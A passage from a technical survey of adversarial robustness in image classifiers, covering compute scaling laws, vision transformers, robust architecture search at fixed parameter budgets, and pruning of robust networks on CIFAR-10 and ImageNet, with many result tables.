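The human study provides some independent support. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Their average accuracy across all 10,000 test images was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made the image look like something else. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The agreement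 at 90% is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence, since the sample was only three people and the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

A network could reach human-level accuracy on this test without perceiving images as people do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including ones that look like noise to a person. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of one class varied in about 20. Across 18 networks, those whose images varied in fewer directions tended to have higher robust accuracy. Even the most robust networks remained far from the human range, and the scaling law doesn't describe this gap.

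### A flatter curve from less data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about compute. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, in four sizes from 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss function, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million generated images. They then took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of compute and fitted

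$$\text{accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by about 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. The exponent is rounded to one digit, so the gain could be from about 0.7 to 2.1 points. The fit was also fairly loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.76.

This exponent doesn't isolate the effect of network size, because the formula treats compute the same whether it comes from a larger network, more attack steps or more epochs. To separate these effects, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a second model to predict robust accuracy from the training choices. Generated data, the loss function and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. Without generated data, results depended heavily on the loss function and on whether training averaged the weights. With generated data, these choices mattered less and network size mattered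 more.

That finding helps reconcile the two studies. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million generated images, so their large networks had little new to learn from, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues increased network size and data together. The finding also exposes a weakness in the simple law, which adds the effects of size and data and so implies that extra parameters reduce the loss by the same amount whatever the dataset.

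Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published 70-layer network with a reported accuracy of 63.58%. Their version reached 59.92%, although they had checked the code and settings carefully. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. They trained each configuration only once, so it's hard to tell how much of such a gap is due to chance.

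### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into small patches and learn which patches to relate to one another, instead of sliding filters across the image. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained two sizes on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. They also reported the training speed of each on the same hardware, which allows a comparison at nearly equal compute:

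| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Relative training time | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 1.0 | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 3.0 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 16.3 | 74.97% |

When both transformers train for 2,000 epochs, the larger one leads by 0.9 points. When the smaller one trains for 6,000 epochs, which takes slightly less time than 2,000 epochs of the larger, the smaller one leads by 0.35 points. The wide residual networks showed the same reversal, though their architecture is very different. The 0.35-point lead is small enough to be chance, since each setting was run only once, but it shows that the smaller transformer can at least roughly match the larger one at this budget.

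Wu, Song and colleagues didn't train the smaller transformer for the roughly 32,500 epochs that would take as long as training the larger one, so the 74.97% result doesn't show that the larger one is the better choice at a higher budget. The scaling law for wide residual networks does predict that the best size rises with the budget.

ViT-B/2 has less than a third of the parameters of the 267-million-parameter wide residual network that held the record, but needs 56% as much computation per image. It scored 0.6 points higher after the same number of epochs. Both networks were trained with the same pool of generated images, but with different optimizers and TRADES penalties. The larger transformer also beat the 366-million-parameter wide residual network by 1.3 points, with fewer parameters and fewer distinct training images. A formula fitted to one architecture can't predict such gains.

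### Current records

The transformers don't appear on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where the 73.71% network still held first place in April 2026. The second entry adds an operation to that network. This at first appeared to raise its accuracy to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced the figure to 73.10%. The 79-million-parameter network is third, ahead of several with 267 million. On RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a 267-million-parameter wide residual network is first with 42.66%. Wu, Song and colleagues reported 44.07% for their larger transformer and 42.74% for the smaller one.

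Larger networks do best on ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. The best model in the collection of Croce and colleagues is Swin-L, a large transformer, with 59.68% robust accuracy. In four networks of another design, ConvNeXt, from Singh, Croce and Hein, robust accuracy rises steadily with size, from 49.46% to 57.70%.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web. It reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Earlier robust models had at most about 200 million parameters. To save compute, they did most of the training on small images with a single attack step, then switched briefly to full-sized images and three steps. In a test on a smaller transformer, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut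 that stage's compute by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

This result shows that adversarial training continues to improve at a scale far beyond CIFAR-10, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from network size, because the network, the dataset and the training method all changed at once. The ConvNeXt results don't isolate size either, since a larger network needs more compute for every image. Results from two architectures on CIFAR-10 therefore support the advantage of smaller networks at equal compute, but these results don't test it on ImageNet.

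Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that robustness rose more with a tenfold increase in model size than with a tenfold increase in data. The models also differed in architecture and training objective, so these results may not reflect the effects of size and data alone.

### Using a law outside its range

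A scaling law is most reliable within the range of sizes and datasets used to fit it. The three methods that Bartoldson and colleagues tried give similar answers in that range, but at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 40,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main fit, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for the same image generator. These losses correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The first method assumes that the loss keeps falling, while the other two assume a floor. The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs for human performance requires extrapolating to 100,000 times more compute still, and is best read as a sign that the current method would need an impractical amount of compute.

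*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions more generally that the exponents of such laws aren't necessarily universal, and that the form of the curve may result from fitting too restrictive a function. A useful check is to fit the law without the largest networks and see whether it predicts their results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) did this for adversarially trained language models and correctly predicted the resources needed to defend the largest one. When training used a weaker attack, however, no model of any size reached the target.

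Scaling laws for image networks also depend on the training method. If the largest wide residual networks needed a stronger TRADES penalty than the fixed one used in these runs, the law underestimates the value of size, and the network sizes it predicts to be optimal are somewhat too small.

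## Architecture search and design under a fixed parameter budget

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ in robustness because of their shape, meaning the number of layers, the width of each part and how the parts connect. Scaling-law studies vary size and keep shape nearly constant. Architecture research can instead fix the parameter count and vary the shape, which shows how much of the robustness gap between a small and a large network could come from design alone.

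### How architecture search works

Architecture search automates the choice of a network design. It starts from a search space, the set of possible designs. Many searches design only a small group of layers, called a cell, and build the network by stacking copies of it. A cell consists of nodes, which hold intermediate results, and edges between them. For each edge, the search picks an operation, such as a convolution, a copy of the input or no connection.

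Training every candidate separately would take too long, so many searches train a single supernet that contains all of them. Each training step switches on a random selection of operations and updates only their weights. A candidate then inherits its weights from the supernet, and researchers score it by its accuracy under attack, with little or no further training. This works only if candidates rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training.

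A search for robust designs also needs a parameter budget. Convolutions have parameters, while copies and missing connections have none, so without a limit the highest-scoring design may simply be one of the largest. In an example from hand-made design, *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the filters of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 3×3 to 7×7. This raised robust accuracy from 30.4% to 34.7% but also tripled the parameter count, from 25.6 to 75.9 million. When the paper later compared three ways of enlarging a better network to about 46 million parameters, larger filters came last with 41.0%, behind extra width with 41.4% and extra depth with 42.1%.

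### RobNet and the placement of convolutions

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) searched for robust cells on CIFAR-10. Each cell has 14 edges, and each edge can hold a 3×3 convolution, an identity connection, both or neither, so there are $4^{14}$ (about 268 million) possible cells. They trained a supernet on PGD adversarial examples, sampled 1,000 cells from it and trained each for three more epochs. The average robust accuracy was 50.3%, but many cells scored far lower.

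To find out what the robust cells had in common, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that separated the 300 most robust cells from the 300 least robust by their operations. It classified 98.7% of those 600 cells correctly, and nearly all of its weights were positive, so adding almost any operation made a cell more likely to be in the robust group. They concluded that dense connections improve robustness. Denser cells also tend to have more convolutions, and therefore more parameters, so part of this effect is probably due to size. Size can't explain all of it, because half of the possible operations are copies, which add no parameters.

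Guo and colleagues then sampled 100 cells at each of three parameter budgets. They defined the budgets by the number of convolutions, which the parameter count rises with in their search space: fewer than 7, from 8 to 10, and more than 11, out of a maximum of 14. Larger budgets gave clearly higher robust accuracy. At the small and medium budgets, robust accuracy was also higher when more of a cell's convolutions were on direct edges, which link each node to the next, instead of on edges that skip over nodes. This pattern was not obvious at the large budget. The budgets are fairly wide, so cells within each still differ somewhat in size. For example, cells with three and six convolutions both count as small.

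The final networks, called RobNets, seemed to need far fewer parameters than hand-designed ones. RobNet-free, whose cells can differ from one another, has 5.5 million parameters and reached 52.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 50.3% for RobNet-large-v2 (33.4 million parameters) and 46.9% for WRN-28-10 (36.5 million).

That advantage over WRN-28-10 reversed under a different training method. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lu and colleagues trained RobNet-large-v2 and WRN-28-10 with TRADES, and WRN-28-10 led by 51.7% to 47.5% under AutoAttack. It also led under PGD, so the stronger attack doesn't explain the reversal. One possible cause is that the earlier comparison trained WRN-28-10 for too long, since Rice and colleagues found that it can lose about eight points of robust accuracy that way.

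### Searching for a particular size

Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, pointed out another problem with supernets. The cells all start with the same number of channels but differ in size. In one of their supernets, the computation per image ranged from 304 to 1,344 million FLOPs. The search tends to pick a large cell. Researchers then widen that cell to the final size, but a different cell might have done better at that size.

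Their remedy, multi-shot search, trains eight supernets with between 12 and 64 initial channels and scores each cell in all of them. The score $r$ is the average of clean and attacked accuracy. For each cell, they fit a curve that levels off as the computation $C$ increases:

$$r(C)=\frac{a}{1+(C/e^{b})^{c}}$$

The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ differ from cell to cell. When $c$ is negative, the score rises towards $a$. The search then picks the cell with the highest predicted score at the target computation. The choice of cell does depend on the target:

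| Cell | Score at 24 channels | Score at 64 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Best in an ordinary search at 24 channels | 0.594 (329 million FLOPs) | 0.636 (2,140 million) |
| Best in a multi-shot search for 2,000 million FLOPs | 0.572 (261 million FLOPs) | 0.648 (1,708 million) |

Extra computation explains only part of the first cell's lead at 24 channels. Interpolating between the second cell's scores gives about 0.58 at 329 million FLOPs, still below the first cell's 0.594. At the larger size, the second cell leads while using less computation. The best cell therefore depends on the budget, and a design that wins among small networks may be a poor choice for large ones.

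The gain over an ordinary design was modest. MSRobNet-1000, which Ning and colleagues found with this method, averaged 52.3% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 51.5% for ResNet-18. The two need similar computation, but MSRobNet-1000 has 3.2 million parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.2 million. A larger version beat RobNet-large by four points at equal computation, but that comparison is less informative because the RobNet figures come from the 2019 study. ResNet-18 scored 45.1% in that study and 51.5% in this one, so differences in training changed the result for a single architecture by more than the four-point gain.

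Ning and colleagues also tested where a search can save computation. When they trained the supernet on seven-step PGD, scoring cells with a single-step attack gave almost the same ranking as scoring them with PGD (a rank correlation of 0.97). The correlation fell to 0.085, little better than random, when they trained the supernet on single-step attacks instead.

### Where a wide residual network needs its parameters

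*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* took a simpler approach than architecture search and varied the depth and width of each part of WRN-34-10. Each of this network's three stages has five blocks, and a typical block, with two convolutions, has the following costs:

| Stage | Grid | Parameters per block | Multiply-adds per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32×32 | 0.46 million | 472 million |
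| Second | 16×16 | 1.84 million | 472 million |
| Last | 8×8 | 7.37 million | 472 million |

Every block takes the same amount of computation, but the last stage holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters.

The study trained 125 layouts with PGD on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. Among layouts near 20 million, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD differed by about 6 points. The five best layouts had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, for a total of 22 million parameters. The standard layout has about twice as many parameters and ranked 45th.

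In further experiments that changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. This helps explain why the largest networks did poorly. Given the block sizes above, a layout in this grid can exceed 80 million parameters only if its last stage has all nine blocks. Comparing networks of 80 and 20 million parameters therefore also compares last stages with many blocks to last stages with few, and doesn't show that adding parameters to any stage lowers robustness.

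Changing the width gave similar results in the study. Reducing the widening factor of the last stage from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to about 54% or 55% and left the model with just 17 million parameters. Reducing it to 2 lowered robust accuracy, and removing the last stage lowered it by 2 points. Combining the best depths with the best widths brought no further gain.

The study then scaled this layout, with its narrow last stage, up and down:

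| Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Ratio of PGD to clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% | 0.63 |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% | 0.64 |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% | 0.63 |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% | 0.63 |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% | 0.63 |

The first fourfold increase in parameters added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, the next added 0.9, and the last, from 17 to 68 million, added 0.4. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy is about 0.63 for both the smallest and largest networks, so the larger networks gained mainly through higher clean accuracy, like the deeper networks of Xie and Yuille. The 4.27-million-parameter network beat the standard WRN-34-10, which is more than ten times as large. All these networks were trained on the same 50,000 images with the original form of adversarial training, and more data or a stronger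 penalty might have helped the largest ones.

To test the effect of shape at equal size, the study compared the largest of these networks, WRN-34-R, with WRN-34-12, a standard design with 66.5 million parameters. WRN-34-R was more robust under AutoAttack with each of four training methods, by 0.9 points with PGD training, 1.6 with TRADES, 1.3 with the related method MART, and 0.6 with 500,000 extra images. Applying the same rule to VGG-11, an older design without residual connections, removed over a third of its parameters and raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%.

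The proposed explanation is that a thinner last stage makes the whole network smoother. Reducing that stage's depth or width lowered an attack-based estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage made only that stage smoother. The results don't support another plausible explanation, that the thinner network overfits less. WRN-34-R lost 4.3 points of accuracy under PGD between its best point and the end of PGD training, compared with 3.2 for WRN-34-12.

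### Deep, narrow residual networks

Huang, Lu and their co-workers extended this approach to more than 1,200 networks, including 343 depth layouts and 512 width layouts. They report that neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their figures suggest that depth did. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.56 for depth, so the deeper of two networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and 0.22 for width, so the wider network was more robust about 61% of the time.

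The best networks again had a thin last stage. On average, they had twice as many blocks in each of the first two stages as in the last, with widening factors in a ratio of 2 to 2.5 to 1. Huang and colleagues then varied the balance between depth and width while keeping computation fixed. Robust accuracy peaked when blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and widening factors, then fell quickly as that share grew. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and factors that add up to 30, a share of 29%. Their replacement has 35 blocks and factors that add up to 15, a share of 70%.

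They also redesigned the blocks. The new block reduces the number of channels before its main convolution, splits that convolution into smaller parallel ones, and includes a module that strengthens or weakens whole channels. In a network with about 267 million parameters, the new block raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 54.5% to 57.8%, with almost no change in parameters or computation.

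Networks that combine the new blocks and the new proportions are called RobustResNets. Huang and colleagues compared them with standard networks and with the results of three architecture searches. Two of these searches, AdvRush and RACL, favour smooth networks. According to *HERCULES* (2026), AdvRush penalizes sharp curvature in the loss, and RACL penalizes an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. All of the networks below trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over three runs:

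| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 million | 5.1 billion | 47.5% |
| RACL | 32.5 million | 4.9 billion | 51.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 51.7% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 million | 5.0 billion | 52.9% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 54.4% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 52.8% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 56.3% |

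The first five networks need about the same computation, but their robust accuracies differ by almost seven points. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the parameters by seven and adds only 1.1 points. RobustResNet-A1 has a fourteenth of WRN-70-16's parameters, yet its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher. Within each family the larger network is more robust, so comparing those two networks alone doesn't show that smaller networks are more robust in general.

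The advantage of the new shape may be smaller with better training. With basic training, RobustResNet-A4 led WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points. With a more advanced method, but still without extra images, it reached 61.1%, one point above the best published WRN-70-16 result of 60.1%, though the two networks in this second comparison had different training recipes.

### A fixed parameter budget on ImageNet

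Peng and colleagues, who had seen how larger filters inflate the parameter count, held it near 26 million while they tested the components of ResNet-50 one by one. They trained more than 150 models on ImageNet and derived 18 design rules, then combined the changes that helped. These are the accuracies after each step, with PGD limited to 4/255:

| Cumulative change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
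|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| Blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6, 3 to 5, 8, 13, 1 | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| Convolutions split into two groups | 58.0% | 33.9% |
| Wider first layer and later downsampling | 57.8% | 34.9% |
| Module that reweights channels | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 62.0% | 39.5% |
| First normalization layer of each block removed | 62.3% | 39.9% |

The total gain is 9.5 points, with little change in parameter count. The two largest gains, 2.9 points each, came from moving blocks out of the last stage and from replacing ReLU with SiLU, a smoother function that has no parameters.

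Peng and colleagues used single-step adversarial training in these tests for speed, then trained the finished network, RobArch-S, with multi-step attacks. RobArch-S reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for a ResNet-50 trained with the same settings and 38.1% for a wider ResNet-50 with 69 million parameters. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also rose, from 0.55 for ResNet-50 to 0.63 for RobArch-S, so the gain isn't only a result of better clean accuracy.

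The RobArch networks' lead over XCiT, a newer transformer design, was much smaller, at 2.4, 1.0 and 1.3 points for networks of 26, 46 and 104 million parameters. A large gain from redesign can therefore partly reflect a weak starting point. Size still mattered within the RobArch family, where the largest network, with four times the parameters of the smallest, reached 48.9%.

Computation increased even though the parameter count was fixed. The new depth layout has 27 blocks instead of ResNet-50's 16, which requires roughly 60% more computation per image if the block widths are the same. Downsampling later adds more, because the early layers then process higher-resolution feature maps.

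Several of the detailed rules conflict with results on CIFAR-10. Dense connections seemed important in the RobNet experiments, but Peng and colleagues found almost no benefit at a fixed parameter count. The standard module for reweighting channels helped on ImageNet, but Huang and colleagues found that it lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 unless they added a bypass around it. SiLU was no better than ReLU in most of their basic training runs. Single-step training may also have influenced the ImageNet rules, since it failed completely for some designs, including those with 3×3 or 5×5 filters in the first layer. The best-supported rule is to use a deep, fairly narrow network with a small last stage, which did well in both studies.

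### Benchmarks and searches since 2023

Benchmarks let researchers compare search methods by looking up results instead of training new networks. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports attacks on all 6,466 distinct designs in a common search space after standard training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, then trained the same designs adversarially, three times on each of three datasets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours.

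The two benchmarks rank designs very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.38 between accuracy under PGD after standard training and after adversarial training. Clean accuracy after standard training predicts robustness after adversarial training much better, with a correlation of 0.97. This correlation comes mainly from the weaker designs, and the order varies more near the top. Even so, the best searches based on clean accuracy found networks with 47.8% robust accuracy on average, compared with 48.1% for searches based on PGD accuracy and 48.2% for the best design in the whole space.

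In the ten best designs, most edges hold a 3×3 convolution, the operation with the most parameters. The benchmark sets no parameter budget, so these designs may do well largely because they are bigger. However, one edge works best as a plain copy, so putting a convolution on every edge does not give the most robust design.

The low correlation between the two rankings also matters for *NERO-Net*, in which Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) evolved networks using standard training only. They argue that adversarial training during a search hides what the architecture itself contributes. Their best network scored 93% on clean images and 47% against a single-step attack. They chose this weak attack because a stronger one would probably have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving the search no basis for selection. After adversarial training, the network reached about 40%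 under AutoAttack, well below the 51.7% of WRN-28-10 in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, so robustness to a weak attack after standard training did not guarantee a good design for adversarial training.

Fixed design rules might also be too rigid. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, trained a program to shrink large networks to budgets of 5 to 40 billion operations, with a different layout for each dataset and attack. Against AutoAttack, the program kept more of the first two stages and cut more of the last than it did against weaker attacks. This agrees with the rule about thin last stages, but a defender usually doesn't know which attack to expect. The program also scored each candidate on only 256 images, so chance alone can shift measured accuracy by about six points either way.

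*GRAPE* separates the contributions of shape and training method more clearly than most work in this area. Its method starts with a version of ResNet-18 whose blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, then widens them in steps during adversarial training. Before each step, it estimates how many independent directions a block's output uses under attack, divides this by the block's current internal width, and widens the block with the highest result. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, at nearly equal computation:

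| Method | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.00 | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.75 | 53.28% |
| Stabilized training only | 1.00 | 56.05% |
| Stabilized training, growth in a fixed order | 1.00 | 56.52% |
| Stabilized training, guided growth | 0.79 | 56.94% |

Stabilized training, which makes the result less sensitive to small changes in the weights, accounts for 4.35 points of the 5.24-point gain. Growing the network in a fixed order adds 0.47 points, even though the final architecture is still ResNet-18. Guided growth, which changes the final architecture, adds another 0.42 points with 21% fewer parameters. Without stabilization, guided growth gains 1.58 points, so part of its benefit overlaps with that of stabilization. The gains of 0.47 and 0.42 points could easily be due to chance.

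### Matching parameters, computation or memory

The choice of budget can change the size of an advantage. WRN-34-R puts more of its parameters in the early stages, where they are cheap to store but expensive to run. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it beat a standard network of equal size by 1.3 points, but used twice the computation:

| Network | Parameters | Multiply-adds | AutoAttack accuracy |
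|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 52.0% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.2% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.6% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 55.5% |

WRN-34-R still beats WRN-46-14, which needs about the same computation, but by only 0.6 points, so about half of its advantage disappears. RobustResNet-A2 beats WRN-34-12 by 3.5 points with far fewer parameters and only slightly more computation, so its advantage hardly depends on the budget.

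The choice between designs that are about equally robust can also depend on whether the budget limits storage or computation. The best depth layout of WRN-34-10 has half the parameters of the standard network but needs about 14% more computation, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15. Narrowing the last stage to a width factor of 4 reduces the parameters by 63% and the computation by about 28%. Both designs therefore improve on the standard network when storage is limited, but only the narrower one does when computation is limited.

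Memory use depends on both the weights and the layer outputs. At four bytes per number, the weights of WRN-34-R take up about 272 megabytes, while the output of one of its first-stage layers takes up 1.3 megabytes for a single image. A parameter budget is therefore a good substitute for a memory budget when such a network classifies one image at a time. But training has to store the outputs of many layers for a whole batch of images. The first-stage outputs of WRN-34-R are 67% larger than those of WRN-34-12, so the two can need quite different amounts of memory in training despite their equal parameter counts.

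On CIFAR-10, layouts with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points, more than the 4.5 points gained by scaling one good layout from 1 to 68 million, but the 6-point range includes some very poor layouts. Among reasonable designs, moving width between stages changed AutoAttack accuracy by about 0.6 to 1.6 points at equal size, and changing the blocks and proportions together changed it by about 3 points at equal computation. On ImageNet, redesigning ResNet-50 gained 9 points at equal size, though with more computation. Shape alone could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two networks of different sizes and designs, or hide a real benefit of size. The larger RobustResNets and RobArch networks were still more robust than the smaller ones, so shape doesn't remove the benefit of size.

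## Pruning, quantization and distillation of robust networks

The experiments so far mostly tested each network at the size it was trained, so they can't show whether robustness needs extra parameters during training, afterwards or both. Compression separates the training size from the final size, because it starts with a large network and ends with a smaller one.

Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. At a pruning rate of 90%, one weight in ten remains. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole filters and so leaves an ordinary, narrower network. Developers usually train the full network, prune it and then train the remaining weights further, which is called fine-tuning. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 32, and leaves the parameter count unchanged. Distillation trains a small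 "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher".

To prune for robustness, a developer can choose the weights by their effect on attacked images. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write this as a search for a mask $m$ of zeros and ones:

$$\min_{\|m\|_0\leq k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\leq\epsilon}L(\theta\odot m,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of weights to keep, and $\theta\odot m$ is the network with the other weights set to zero. There are too many masks to try them all, so every method uses a heuristic. The simplest is to remove the weights closest to zero.

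### Pruned networks and small networks trained from scratch

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, compared two ways of getting a small robust network. They adversarially trained networks of five widths from scratch. They also pruned filters from the wider networks during adversarial training until these had the same layers and parameter count as the narrower ones.

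On MNIST, Ye and colleagues used the same small design as Mądry and colleagues, and the two narrowest networks again failed when trained from scratch, giving every image the same label. Yet when they pruned a network eight times as wide down to the size of the narrowest, about 13,000 parameters, it classified 97.3% of clean digits correctly and 92.2% under PGD. Robust weights therefore existed at that size, but training from scratch had failed to find them. Ye and colleagues also tried seven weight initializations, with ten random seeds each. Only two combinations of initialization and optimizer ever avoided the failure, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned one.

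The results on CIFAR-10 were less dramatic. These are the PGD accuracies for versions of ResNet-18:

| Width relative to ResNet-18 | Trained from scratch | Pruned from full width |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 34.40% | 37.99% |
| 1/8 | 42.45% | 42.86% |
| 1/4 | 44.99% | 47.19% |
| 1/2 | 47.28% | 48.00% |
| Full | 49.31% | – |

The narrowest network, with roughly 1/256 of the full network's parameters, scored 14.9 points below the full network when trained from scratch. Pruning a large network down to this width recovered only 3.6 of those points. At a quarter of the full width, the gap was much smaller, and pruning recovered about half of it. Ye and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 baselines for 300 epochs, and for longer if the loss was still falling, so too little training probably doesn't explain the difference.

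Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, found larger differences with unstructured pruning. Their method gives every weight an importance score, which starts in proportion to the trained weight. During 20 epochs of adversarial training, the network uses only the weights with the highest scores, while gradient descent updates all the scores and leaves the weights alone. The method then discards the low-scoring weights and fine-tunes the rest. These are the accuracies of VGG-16, which has 15.3 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD:

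| Pruning rate | Sparse network trained from scratch | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% |

At 99% pruning, only about 153,000 weights remain, and HYDRA beats training from scratch by 17 points. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, lowered the accuracy of the full network and the 95% pruned network by nearly the same amount, to 48.3% and 44.8%.

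The effect of pruning also depends on the starting network and the task. After 95% pruning, WRN-28-4 had about 306,000 weights and reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD, more than the full VGG-16 with fifty times as many weights. Sehwag and colleagues report that the much larger WRN-28-10 lost only 0.3 points after 90% pruning. On ImageNet, though, a ResNet-50 fell from 32.0% to 21.4% after 95% pruning and to 13.0% after 99%. A network may have fewer spare weights on a harder task than on CIFAR-10.

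### What a pruned network inherits

A pruned network can inherit trained weights, a choice of connections or both. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced HYDRA's initial scores with random ones, robust accuracy at 90% pruning fell to about 45%, slightly below that of a network trained from scratch. The remaining weights still came from the trained network, so at this pruning rate inherited weights were of little use without a good choice of connections. At 99% pruning, however, networks with random initial scores beat those trained from scratch by about 12 points.

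In another experiment, pruning alone made a network much more robust. Sehwag and colleagues started with a VGG-16 that had standard training and 0% robust accuracy. They used adversarial examples to choose which half of its weights to remove, and left the other half unchanged. This raised robust accuracy to 43.5%, compared with 51.9% for the full network after adversarial training. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, because it involves 15.3 million yes-or-no decisions.

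RobustBird, one of the methods that Piras and colleagues retested, finds a sparse network during a preliminary round of adversarial training and then trains it. With 95% of ResNet-18's weights removed, it reached 44.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.45% for HYDRA. A sparse network may therefore not need to inherit fully trained weights, though RobustBird still has to start from the full network. A smaller network can inherit even less through architecture search. Wang and colleagues shrink a large design and then adversarially train the smaller one on its own.

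Inheriting only the large network's initial weights was unreliable. Ye and colleagues tried this seven times for the two narrowest MNIST networks, and six attempts failed.

### Robustness can fall before clean accuracy

Piras and colleagues retested 11 pruning methods with AutoAttack. The table below gives the clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of ResNet-18 pruned with three of these methods. HARP learns a separate pruning rate for each layer. PwoA combines pruning with distillation, using the unpruned robust network as the teacher.

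| Method | Unpruned | 90% pruned | 95% pruned | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.38% / 45.40% | 83.38% / 45.69% | 83.11% / 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 79.28% / 46.92% | 76.74% / 43.34% | 76.16% / 42.45% | 72.21% / 38.80% |
| PwoA | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.29% / 45.35% | 82.58% / 41.25% | 76.33% / 28.95% |

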